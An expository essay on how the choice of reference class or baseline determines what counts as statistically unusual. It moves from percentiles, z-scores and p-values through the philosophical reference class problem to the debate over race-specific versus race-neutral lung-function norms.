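# Reference Classes and Baselines: How the Choice of Comparison Decides What Is Statistically Unusual

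## What a statement of rarity compares

Calling something rare, abnormal or statistically significant means comparing it with a baseline, which is the value or spread of values one would otherwise expect. A doctor who calls a child's weight abnormal has compared it with the weights of other children of that age and sex. A company that reports a significant benefit from its drug has compared its trial results with a model of what would happen if the drug did nothing. People often leave the baseline unstated, and two people who use different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same case without either making a mistake. Philosophers call one form of this difficulty the reference class problem, the question of which group should supply the probability for a single person or event. Statisticians have their own long-running dispute over which possible outcomes a test should count.

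The economist Francis Edgeworth brought the word "significant" into statistics in 1885, according to *"Significance", in 1885 and today*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. In one of his examples, he compared the average height of 2,315 criminals with that of 8,585 British men from the general population to find out whether the difference was accidental or meaningful.

A statement of rarity compares a case with a baseline on some measure. In Edgeworth's example, the case is the group of criminals, the measure is average height, and the baseline is the general population. Without a baseline, the statement is neither definitely true nor definitely false. *A Granular Account for Gradable Adjectives* (2009), a paper on the logic of words like "tall", gives the example "John is tall", which can be true if John is compared with men in general and false if he is compared with basketball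 players. People argue less about the measure, but it also matters, because a man of ordinary height may have an extraordinary weight.

### Percentiles and z-scores

The simplest way to place a case is by its percentile, the percentage of the baseline that lies at or below it. Vos (2025), in *Semi-tail Units*, gives the example of a man six feet four inches (193 cm) tall, who is in the tallest 2% of American men. That 2% is a proportion, and Vos points out that it becomes a probability only if someone picks a man at random from that population.

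A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the average of its reference population, meaning the people or things that someone measured to establish the norm. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the values in a group spread around their average.) The formula is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the value for the case, μ is the average of the reference population and σ is its standard deviation. Two of the three quantities have nothing to do with the case. Measurement Toolkit, an online guide that gives the formula for children's growth, takes both the average and the standard deviation from the reference population, so the child contributes only the measured value.

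Suppose a man is 190 cm tall, and compare him with three groups. The figures are round ones, chosen for illustration.

| Comparison group | Average height | Standard deviation | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in a tall country | 184 cm | 7 cm | 0.86 | about 80th |
| Men in a shorter country | 171 cm | 7 cm | 2.71 | about 99.7th |
| Professional basketball players | 199 cm | 9 cm | −1.00 | about 16th |

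In the tall country one man in five is taller than he is, so his height is unremarkable. In the shorter country only about one man in 300 is as tall. Among the players, about 84 in every 100 are taller than he is. His rank changes from row to row although his height does not. The tall country is realistic. *A century of trends in adult human height*, a reanalysis of 1,472 studies covering 200 countries, reports an average height of more than 182.5 cm for Dutch men born in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

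Converting a z-score to a percentile assumes here that heights in each group follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Vos illustrates the effect of this assumption with a score of 27 on the ACT, an American college entrance test, taking the average as 21 and the standard deviation as 5. The z-score is 1.2, which is about the 88th percentile on a normal curve. On a Cauchy distribution with the same middle value and typical spread but much heavier tails, the score is at about the 84th percentile. An average and a standard deviation therefore do not always determine a rank, because the shape of the baseline distribution also matters.

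### Null models and p-values

Many scientific questions, unlike questions about height, have no population to measure. No one can look up how a thousand trials of a useless drug turned out, so researchers describe how the data would arise if the effect in question were absent. They use that description, called the null model, as the baseline. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, defines it in nearly the same way.

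In an example from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a school district assigns 100 pupils at random to a reading app and 100 to their usual lessons, then gives everyone the same test. The app group scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher, with a p-value of 0.034. This means that if the app did nothing and the district had stuck to its plan, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 3 of every 100 such studies.

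A p-value is similar to a percentile. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) describes it as the location of the observed result within a reference distribution. Vos compares it to the ranking of a poker hand. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, 7.6% are two pair or better, which anyone can check by counting because the deck is known. A test ranks a sample among possible samples in the same way, but the researcher does not know the population the sample came from, so the null model has to take the place of the deck.

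A statement of rarity depends on how well the model used for comparison fits the situation, as Edgeworth's other example of 1885 shows. One person chose a suit of cards and another tried to guess it, supposedly by telepathy. In 1,833 trials the guesser was right 510 times, where a chance of one in four predicts 458. Language Log calculates the probability of doing at least that well by luck as about 0.003, assuming that all four suits are equally likely. But people have favourites, and the guesser, who learned the right answer after each try, could pick up the chooser's habits. Suppose both of them name the suits with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.16. The chance that they match on a given trial is the sum of the squares of those numbers, which is 0.279, and the expected number of matches rises to about 511. A score of 510 or more now has a probability of about 55%. Neither model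 includes telepathy, and they differ only in what they assume about the two people's habits. Patra and Jha make the general point that a small p-value is a sign that something in the model is at odds with the data, but that something need not be the assumption of no effect.

### Rare, important, or real

When a researcher calls a result significant, a listener can take this to mean that the result is rare under the baseline, that it is large or important, or that something real probably caused it. Edgeworth meant something close to the last, since he called a difference significant when it was "indicative of the working of a law other than chance". In ordinary English the word suggests importance. In modern technical usage it means only that the result is rare under the baseline, usually with a p-value below 0.05.

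Calling a result rare involves a judgment. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, separates the result's probability, which the assumed model fixes, from the verdict that a result with that probability is rare, which a person reaches in some context. The cutoff of 0.05 is a convention, and not an especially demanding one. Patra and Jha compare a p-value of 0.05 to getting four heads in a row with a fair coin, which is roughly as surprising.

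A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so it does not measure how important the effect is. Before its trial, the school district decided that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of the app. The observed gain of 0.3 exceeds that threshold. A trial with 10,000 pupils in each group and a gain of only 0.03 would yield the same p-value of 0.034. Chance variation in the difference between two averages shrinks with the square root of the group size, so a hundred times as many pupils makes it ten times smaller, which exactly offsets the smaller gain. The two results are equally rare under the null model, but the second gain is too small to justify the cost of the app. A large effect can also produce an unimpressive p-value when the sample is small or the measurements are imprecise, as Wasserstein and Lazar note.

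People most often go wrong on the claim about a real cause, for example by reading a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the result is a fluke. Matthews (2026), looking back at the Association's statement ten years on, explains that researchers calculate the p-value on the assumption that the result is a fluke, and concludes that it cannot also be used to decide whether that assumption is valid. That may be a little too strong, since Wasserstein and Lazar allow that a small p-value can count as evidence against the null model or the assumptions behind it. But a p-value alone cannot give the probability that an effect is real. That also requires a base rate, which is how common a condition is in a stated population before anyone considers the evidence about the case at hand.

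The share of significant results that are wrong depends on how many of the tested effects are real, as a calculation in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate drugs and 100 of them work. Its tests pick up 80% of the drugs that work, which gives 80 true discoveries. With a cutoff of 0.05, they also flag 5% of the 900 that don't, which gives 45 false ones. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are wrong. If half of the candidates had worked, the same tests and cutoff would have produced 400 true discoveries and 25 false ones, and about 6% would be wrong. If none had worked, every significant result would be wrong, which is what Colquhoun expects from trials of homeopathic pills identical to the placebo.

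*A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* does not dispute this arithmetic, but it does dispute the assumption that only 10% of tested hypotheses are true. If at least 55% are true, the share of significant results that are false drops to 5% or below, and there is little reason to tighten the cutoff as drastically as Colquhoun wanted. Colquhoun sees no reason to think that half of all tests concern genuine effects. A p-value can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how often the hypotheses researchers choose to test are true.

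A base rate also depends on the population it describes, so using one means choosing a baseline. Colquhoun discusses a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, a condition that sometimes leads to dementia. The test detects 80% of people who have the condition and correctly clears 95% of those who don't. Just over 1% of the whole population has it, compared with about 5% of people over 60. If 10,000 people from the whole population are screened, taking the rate as 1%, the test gives 80 correct positives and 495 false ones, so 86% of the positives are false alarms. If 10,000 people over 60 are screened, it gives 400 correct positives and 475 false ones, so 54% are false alarms. A 65-year-old who tests positive belongs to both populations, so either percentage could be applied to that person.

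### Relative is not arbitrary

Once the baseline and the measure are fixed, a statement of rarity is either right or wrong. Edgeworth, assuming four equally likely suits, put the chance of 510 correct guesses at 0.00004, but the correct figure for that model is about 0.003, nearly 80 times as large. The 55% that comes from shared preferences is the right answer to a different question, so it does not correct his arithmetic. Anyone who puts the man of 190 cm at the 95th percentile in the tall country has also miscalculated.

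In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that probability in general works this way. He calls it "fundamentally a two-place notion", always the probability of one thing given another. On that view, an event has no single true probability independent of the reference class, just as the man's height has no single true percentile. Hájek concedes that a problem about knowledge remains, since a person forming a belief or making a decision still needs to know which probability to use.

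Some reasons for choosing a baseline are better than others. A basketball scout and a builder deciding how high to make a doorway both care about height, but it would be a mistake for either to use the other's baseline.

Several parts of a baseline can change while the case and the measure stay the same. A person belongs to many groups, as the 65-year-old does, and a condition may be common in one and uncommon in another. A norm depends on whom the researchers measured, and a trend depends on the years used as its starting point. A null model depends on which outcomes it treats as equally likely, or on the pool from which it draws at random. Whether a case stands out can also depend on the group around it. The probability in a statistical test covers outcomes that never happened, so someone has to decide which of them to include, and whether to keep only those that resemble the actual data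 in some respect. A researcher who makes enough comparisons will find something rare by luck alone, so the number of comparisons is also part of the baseline.

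## Which class a single case belongs to

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn asked how to work out the chance that John Smith, an imagined man of fifty, would live to sixty-one. If eight in ten men of fifty live that long, this suggests 80%, but Smith is also English and has consumption (tuberculosis). Venn pointed out that every person has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which puts him in a different group. Nothing about the man shows which group to use. In another version of the example, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All of these figures can be correct at once, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

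True statements about everyone in a group cannot conflict over a single case. If nobody with Smith's cancer lives five years, then Smith will not, whatever else is true of men or residents of India. Percentages between 0 and 100 can support opposite predictions about Smith and still all be true, because each describes a group and he is only one member of it.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defines probability as a relation between two classes. For a die, the reference class might be all throws, and the attribute class all throws that land on six. The probability is the limit that the share of throws landing on six approaches as the throws continue. Reichenbach calls a probability statement that leaves out the reference class "elliptic", meaning incomplete, because it makes sense only where the context supplies the missing class. In a 1949 book,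 he described how one event can belong to many reference classes that give different probabilities, and called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available.

### What counts as reliable

Venn had already given the reasoning behind this rule. Nobody judges Smith's chance of surviving the year by the death rate of all animals, which Venn imagined to be 99 in 100, because animals in general resemble Smith in so few respects. Each further attribute that the members of a class share with him makes the class a better guide but leaves fewer cases to count. Venn advised widening the class only as long as the gain from having more cases outweighs the loss from their being less like Smith.

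Reichenbach's rule sets no standard for how precise a rate must be, so two doctors who follow it faithfully can choose different classes. Suppose a doctor finds records of ten men very much like Smith, two of whom died within a year. The observed rate is 20%, but with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to about 56%. If the doctor also has records of 1,000 men who are less like Smith, and 200 of them died within a year, the rate is again 20% but the interval narrows to about 18% to 23%. One doctor might choose the smaller class because the men in it are more like Smith, while another might choose the larger class because its rate is more precise.

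A large sample can also be unreliable because conditions have changed. A thousand records of consumptives from Venn's day would give a precise death rate, but it would not apply to a patient today, since antibiotics now cure most cases. A reliable class therefore needs both enough cases and a judgment that future cases will resemble them. Statisticians can avoid relying on a single class by pooling, which blends the figures for a narrow group with those for a broader one, but someone still has to choose the broader group.

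### Classes that overlap

The rule ranks nested classes, such as men, men of fifty and consumptive men of fifty. Venn thought the nested case was the mild form of the difficulty. In the form he called aggravated, the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives. A consumptive Englishman belongs to both classes, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other, so it doesn't settle whether he should go.

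The two figures don't determine whether Smith would benefit. Suppose there are 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives, with 100 people in both groups. If all 100 benefit, the statistics still hold as long as the other 900 English people are harmed and 800 of the other 900 consumptives benefit. If all 100 are harmed, they hold as long as 800 of the other 900 English people are harmed and the other 900 consumptives all benefit. Venn admitted that in practice anyone would go by the state of Smith's lungs, which probably matter more to his health than his birthplace does. But that judgment relies on knowledge about causes, which the percentages don't provide.

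Venn also noticed that an insurance company could tolerate the ambiguity for a while. It could charge Smith either the rate for the English or the rate for consumptives, and its books would balance over many customers because each rate is a true average for its group. The arrangement would fail when consumptive English people found out that they could pay less by calling themselves consumptives. The death rate among the company's English customers would then rise, because the healthiest of them in Madeira had left the group. The rate among its consumptive customers would rise too, because the new arrivals were the worst risks. Venn concluded that the only rational plan was to collect separate figures for consumptive English people.

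Sometimes no one can collect those figures. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss an example by the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Alfred went to a rodeo, and we want to know whether he paid to get in. Of all the people there, 99% did not pay. Alfred is a former boy scout, and only 10% of the former scouts there did not pay. He is also Canadian, and 33% of the Canadians did not pay, but he is the only Canadian former scout who went.

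Reichenbach's rule eliminates the 99%, because the scouts and the Canadians are both narrower classes than the whole crowd. It doesn't settle whether to use 10% or 33%, because some scouts are not Canadian and some Canadians were never scouts. Roth and Tolbert formally define the problem as arising when a case belongs to two classes, neither inside the other, that give different probabilities. Looking at people who belong to both classes doesn't help here, because Alfred is the only one.

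Reichenbach held that in such cases one cannot draw a conclusion without more information about the overlap. An investigator could look for Canadian former scouts at other rodeos, but deciding that those rodeos are similar enough to count is also a choice of reference class.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that a reasonable conclusion is often possible even so. The method is to form every pair made up of one scout and one Canadian, keep the pairs in which both people paid or neither did, and work out the share in which neither paid. Alfred paired with himself is one of these pairs. If a and b are the rates in the two classes, the answer is

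ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.33, Alfred has about a 5% chance of not having paid. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the chance would be 50%, which seems right when the evidence points equally strongly both ways. Thorn justifies using the class of pairs by arguing that it is more specific than either original class, so the usual preference for specific classes favours it.

However, nearly all of these pairs consist of two different people, so they give no information about how scouting and nationality combine in one person. The formula also doesn't use the 99%. If being a scout and being Canadian are unrelated among the people who paid, and also unrelated among those who did not, the ordinary rules of probability give a chance of about 1 in 1,800 that Alfred did not pay. In a crowd where almost nobody pays, belonging to a group that mostly pays is strong evidence of payment,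 and Alfred belongs to two such groups. But if the Canadian scouts had arranged to sneak in without paying, the chance might be close to 100%. Thorn's 5% is a possible answer, but any single number requires an assumption about how the two groups overlap, which the three percentages don't provide.

### The class of one

The class that resembles Alfred most closely contains only Alfred. Its rate of non-payment is either 0% or 100%, as Thorn notes of one-member classes generally, and finding out which would mean finding out whether he paid. Roth and Tolbert make a similar point about a life insurance customer called Alice. An insurer that counts only past customers who were identical to her in every way will find none. A rule that always prefers the narrower class will therefore end with one that is useless for prediction, unless the rule also requires reliable statistics.

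The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that we stop narrowing a class once it is homogeneous, meaning that no further division changes the probability of the outcome. Throws of a fair die are the standard example, since throws made on Tuesdays, with the left hand or after a six all land on six about one time in six. Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class, because splitting it would only waste data. On this view, the description of Smith's class should include his consumption, because it changes his chance of survival, but not his hair colour. The statistician Ronald Fisher similarly required that a class have no recognisable subset with a different rate.

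No one can check Salmon's condition with a finite amount of data. As Roth and Tolbert explain, it covers every possible way of dividing the class, which is far too many to examine. Examining a single division doesn't settle much either. Suppose that half of 200 patients recover, and that a researcher sorts them by month of birth. Each month has about 17 patients, so its recovery rate will often differ from 50% by 10 percentage points or more by chance. The researcher could easily mistake a lucky month for a real subgroup, and could just as easily miss a real 10-point difference between two kinds of patient.

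Some restriction on the divisions is also necessary, or no class with mixed outcomes could be homogeneous. The 200 patients could always be divided into those who recovered and those who did not, giving one group a recovery rate of 100% and the other a rate of 0%. Salmon excluded divisions that use the outcome. That is sensible, but someone must then decide which attributes are legitimate before using the data to test whether a class is homogeneous.

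### Whether a single case has a probability

Richard von Mises, a mathematician who like Reichenbach defined probability as a frequency, concluded that these difficulties come from asking a meaningless question. He held that a probability belongs to a "collective", a long sequence of similar events in which the frequency of an outcome approaches a limit and there is no pattern that a gambler could exploit. His example was an insurance table in which about 1.1% of men aged forty died within the year. He thought it nonsense to say that Mr X, aged forty, has a 1.1% chance of dying within the year. Mr X also belongs to the class of all men and women aged forty, where the rate is a little lower, and to many other classes. Narrowing the class by adding more of Mr X's characteristics would not help, because eventually only Mr X would be left.

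Reichenbach was more lenient. He agreed that probability strictly belongs to classes, but he let people speak of a single event's probability in a derived sense, much as a gambler uses known long-run odds to place one bet. Venn was closer to von Mises. He said that two different figures for Smith's life let us conclude "nothing whatever" about Smith himself, and that the same was true of a single figure.

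The strict view suits the insurance company, which cares about totals. Smith, who has to decide whether to get on the boat, will find it harder to accept. If the statistics for consumptives have nothing to do with him as an individual, it is unclear why he should prefer a treatment that cures 90% of consumptives to one that cures 10%. Most people think the figures give him a reason to. Von Mises's position removes the conflict between the figures by no longer using them to advise individuals.

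### Other theories of probability

Hájek argues that defining probability as something other than a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem, because the main alternative definitions have versions of it too.

The classical theory, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, defines the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of equally possible cases. The answer depends on how we list the cases. Two tosses of a coin can produce no heads, one head or two heads, and on that list the probability of two heads is one in three. If we instead list the cases as heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, the probability is one in four. Experience with coins favours the second list, but the definition alone gives no reason to choose it. For Smith's survival, there is no obvious list.

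In the logical theory, which the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. Smith's survival then has one probability on the evidence that he is English and another on the evidence that he is consumptive. Carnap replied that people should use all the evidence they have. But the degree of support also depends on the language used to describe the evidence and on the measure of support chosen, and Carnap himself described a whole range of measures.

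Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A coin tossed by hand may have an even chance of landing heads, while the same coin tossed by a machine at a fixed speed and height may land heads nearly every time. Anyone describing the set-up has to decide how many conditions to include, just as Venn had to decide how many of Smith's circumstances to consider.

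Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, there is no reference class problem, because any number will do for Smith as long as the person's other numbers agree with it. But most people also want beliefs to respect known frequencies, and then they have to say which ones. In a recent dispute in the philosophy of medicine, Jonathan Fuller recommended that doctors understand the probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief, partly to avoid problems about single cases. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the difficulty, which is to decide which objective considerations should go into the judgment. A doctor who treats the probability as a degree of belief still has to choose between the table for consumptives and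 the table for the English.

Hájek grants that some versions of these theories escape the reference class problem, such as the subjectivism that asks only for consistency. He calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why anyone should let a probability guide a decision. A strict subjectivist can rightly answer that consistency protects a person from accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But one person who gives Smith a 1% chance of living to sixty-one and another who gives him 99% can both be consistent, so consistency alone gives Smith no reason to listen to one rather than the other.

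### Conditional probability as the basic kind

Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical problem of whether Smith has one true probability of living to sixty-one from the epistemological problem of which figure to act on. He dissolves the first by treating every probability as the probability of one thing given another.

Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and use them to define conditional ones:

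P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek reverses the order and takes conditional probability as basic. One of his reasons is that the formula fails in cases where the conditional probability is clear. The chance that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it, is one half. It remains one half even if there is no such thing as the probability that Joe will toss it, in which case the right-hand side of the formula has no value. Similarly, a frequentist can give the probability that Smith lives to sixty-one *given* that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty without first working out the probability that someone fits that description. The figures for Smith are then no longer rival values for his real probability, because each is conditional on a different description of him.

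This explains why the figures do not contradict each other, as Venn had already seen, but it does not help with the decision about Madeira, which belongs to the epistemological problem. Telling Smith to use the probability given everything he knows is good advice where the figures exist. But everything we know about Alfred, taken together, is true only of him, so no frequency can supply the number. To get one, we have to leave out part of what we know, and Reichenbach's rule was meant to settle which part.

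### Probabilities as predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further than Hájek and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines an abstraction, a simplified description that keeps only some facts about a situation, with a predictor, a rule or model that turns the description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and then looked up the rate for such women. The risk was hers in the sense that the method applied to her, but the doctors did not find it in her as they might find a tumour.

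Höltgen extends this even to casinos, where probabilities look most like facts about the world. Treating every pocket on a roulette wheel as equally likely ignores the movement of the wheel and the ball. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built and used a device that took account of this movement to predict results better than equal odds allow.

If this is right, Hájek's "given" clause does not determine a single number either. Two insurers can both describe Smith as a consumptive Englishman of fifty and still give him different chances, because they use different mortality tables. Hájek could reply that the tables are estimates of one true frequency among consumptive Englishmen of fifty, so at least one insurer is wrong. That reply works for a finite group whose members have all died and been counted. It is less convincing for Smith, because his group includes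 men who are still alive, and someone has to decide which years and records to include.

In place of truth, Höltgen judges predictions by calibration. A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that actually happen:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

where each p is a prediction, and each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on 60 of them. Calibration makes predictions useful for decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a nuisance worth 1 point and getting caught in the rain without one costs 3. The expected costs are equal when the chance of rain is 25%. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated at every level, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25% will end up better off in total than with any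 other fixed cutoff.

Höltgen deals with the reference class through calibration, which always refers to a particular set of cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fifty-year-old men have consumption, and that 50 of the consumptives and 18 of the others die within a year. A method that gives every man a 6.8% chance of dying is calibrated on the whole group, since it predicts 68 deaths. But it predicts only about 7 deaths among the consumptives, when 50 of them die. A method that gives consumptives a 50% chance and the others 2% is calibrated on the whole group and on both parts. An insurer with a fixed set of customers could use either method to predict its total payments, but a doctor who treats consumptives needs the second. Höltgen advises choosing a method that can be expected to be calibrated on the sets one cares about.

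This is better than searching for Smith's true probability, because it replaces an unanswerable question with one about the purpose of the prediction. But calibration alone is not enough, as Höltgen notes, since forecasts that always repeat the average are calibrated and tell people very little. The advice also presupposes a method with a good record on the relevant set. No record exists for the consumptive English in Madeira, and there will never be one for Canadian former scouts at the rodeo, so someone can know exactly which set they care about and still have no grounds for choosing a number. Roth and Tolbert accept that this problem remains for individuals, but argue that it shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once and uses multicalibration, a technique that checks them against many overlapping groups.

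Höltgen accepts part of this objection. Someone who makes only a few very high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, cannot count on errors evening out. A method's good record elsewhere still gives the patient some reason to trust it, but she may be right to be more cautious than someone who will face the same choice hundreds of times.

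## The population behind a norm

Doctors rarely pick a reference class for each patient. Most test results come with a range of normal values, based on a reference class that somebody has already picked.

To build such a norm, researchers first measure a reference population, usually people they judge to be healthy. They fit an equation that gives the expected value for a person of a certain age, sex and height, and they estimate how widely healthy people vary around it. Then they choose a cut-off, often the 5th percentile (a z-score of −1.645), and doctors call any value below it abnormal. By definition, one in twenty of the healthy people in the reference population falls below the 5th percentile.

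In spirometry, the standard test of lung function, the patient takes a full breath and blows it out as hard as possible. The machine records the total volume exhaled, called the forced vital capacity or FVC, and the volume that comes out in the first second, called FEV1. If FEV1 is low relative to FVC, the airways are probably obstructed, as in asthma. If both volumes are low but their ratio is normal, the lungs may be unable to fill properly, a pattern called restriction.

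In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published equations that account for race as well as age, sex and height. In 2022 it published a single equation for everyone, called GLI Global. Doctors call it race-neutral, and it doesn't require the patient's race, but *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that it is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations.

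In many studies, Black people's average lung volumes are 12% to 15% lower than those of White people of the same age, sex and height. Suppose a tall Black man has an FEV1 of 2.9 litres and the standard deviation is 0.5 litres. The expected values below are round figures for illustration.

| Norm | Expected FEV1 | z-score | Percentile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 3.45 litres | −1.1 | about 14th | Normal |
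| All groups pooled | 3.75 litres | −1.7 | about 4th | Abnormal |
| White men | 4.00 litres | −2.2 | about 1st | Abnormal |

### Lung function with and without race

In 2024 a team led from Harvard Medical School estimated how many Americans would be classified differently if doctors replaced the 2012 equations with GLI Global. The team applied both methods to measurements from 369,077 people, drawn from American and British health studies and the records of American lung-transplant candidates. They then used a national survey to project the results onto the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test.

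The switch could change whether or how 12.5 million people are classed as having impaired breathing. It could change the medical impairment ratings of 8.16 million people, which help decide compensation for work injuries, and the eligibility of 2.28 million for firefighting jobs. Another 2.05 million people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) could get a different severity grade, and 413,000 veterans could get different disability payments. Most of the changes would go in opposite directions for Black and White people.

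| Outcome under GLI Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired breathing without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe medical impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

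The first row shows an increase of 141% for Black people and a decrease of 69% for White people. Payments would rise by about 17% for Black veterans and fall by about 1% for White veterans. Obstruction was an exception, since the new equation also added about 2 million cases among White people. These numbers are upper estimates of the practical effect in some respects, because the firefighting figures include many people who will never apply for the job and doctors do not diagnose a disease from spirometry alone.

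A lower score can both help and hurt the same person. Under GLI Global, a Black veteran with weak lungs might receive more compensation but be turned down by a fire department. The team also re-ranked the 1,399 people on the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants, when spirometry still affected priority. A 72-year-old Black woman would have gained the most, moving up 150 places, because her FVC of 1.96 litres was 75% of the expected value under the old equations and 65% under the new one.

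Although many verdicts depend on the choice of equations, the two sets predicted illness about equally well. The team calculated how often a randomly chosen person who had a given bad outcome had a worse lung score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A useless score would rank the pair correctly 50% of the time. For death from any cause within ten years, both methods ranked the pair correctly 62% of the time. Across eleven outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission, new lung disease and death, the two never differed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

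A new norm can change millions of labels while accuracy stays the same because it moves the scores of a whole group up or down together. The order of scores within the group hardly changes, and this measure of accuracy depends only on order. But the cut-off stays at −1.645, so everyone whose score crosses it gets a new label.

Hospital records show the same shift. *Global, race-neutral reference equations and pulmonary function test interpretation* (2023) compared the two methods on 8,431 patients at one academic medical centre. With the race-neutral equations, the share of patients classified as having restriction rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among White patients.

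### How each norm can go wrong

Suppose the members of one group have smaller lungs because they have breathed dirtier air, done dustier work or grown up in greater poverty. Researchers usually leave smokers and people with symptoms out of a reference population, but people with mild, unnoticed damage remain, so the group's average includes that damage. If a patient from the group has been harmed in the same way, a doctor who uses that average for comparison will conclude that the patient is normal.

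*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened in the assessment of injured workers. A 1974 study of 244 men exposed to asbestos found lower average lung volumes among the healthy Black workers than among the healthy White ones. It found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a given level of exercise, which suggests that a separate norm was unnecessary for judging fitness to work. The researchers acknowledged that social or economic factors might contribute, but thought they might be unimportant because the racial difference was so consistent. This argument is weak because the difference in living conditions was consistent too. By 1984 the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment included a fixed adjustment for Black people.

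Employers and insurers gained from the adjustment. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning cited the medical profession's guidelines to argue that Black workers did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment and should be kept out of an asbestos lawsuit in Baltimore. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

Using a pooled norm can lead to the opposite mistake. If part of the difference between groups is harmless, for example because people of the same height have different chest and leg proportions, then the pooled average is too high for some healthy people. Suppose the healthy members of a group have an average z-score of −1 on the pooled norm, with the usual spread. About 26% of them will fall below −1.645, a cut-off meant to flag only 5%. These healthy people may face needless tests and worry, or lose a job. In a group whose healthy average is above the pooled one, doctors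 will miss some people who are ill.

Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, using records from 9,147 patients at a Californian medical centre. They also cite a comparison in which FEV1 scores were typically about one standard deviation lower on GLI Global than on equations derived from more than 1,000 healthy Indian adults. When they fitted their own equations to patients with normal results, the ones that included race fitted clearly better. But race explained at most 4% of the variation, and on data held back from the fitting, the advantage of including it was small and did not appear in every check.

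The better fit shows that the groups have different averages, which both sides accept. It does not settle the dispute, because an equation fits a lower average equally well whether harm or harmless variation caused it.

### Evidence that could decide between them

A study cannot decide between two norms if it uses one of them to define the right answer. Zavorsky and colleagues used the race-specific equations as the benchmark. Those equations classed 153 of 976 Black patients as having restriction, while GLI Global classed 278. The researchers counted the extra 125 as false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 15% among the patients whom the race-specific equations had cleared. If GLI Global had been the benchmark, the same 125 would have been missed cases, and the race-specific equations would have missed 45% of all patients with restriction. Neither percentage shows how many of the 125 had anything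 wrong with their lungs.

Evidence from outside the norms, such as mortality, would be more useful. Suppose a Black man and a White man of the same age and height both have an FEV1 of 2.9 litres. If the lower average among Black people is harmless, the Black man is closer to what is healthy for him and should have a lower risk of dying, but if it comes from harm, the two men's risks should be about the same. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies found that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race. This favours the pooled norm, but not decisively, because poverty and worse medical care also shorten lives and could raise the Black man's risk to the White man's even if his lungs were healthy.

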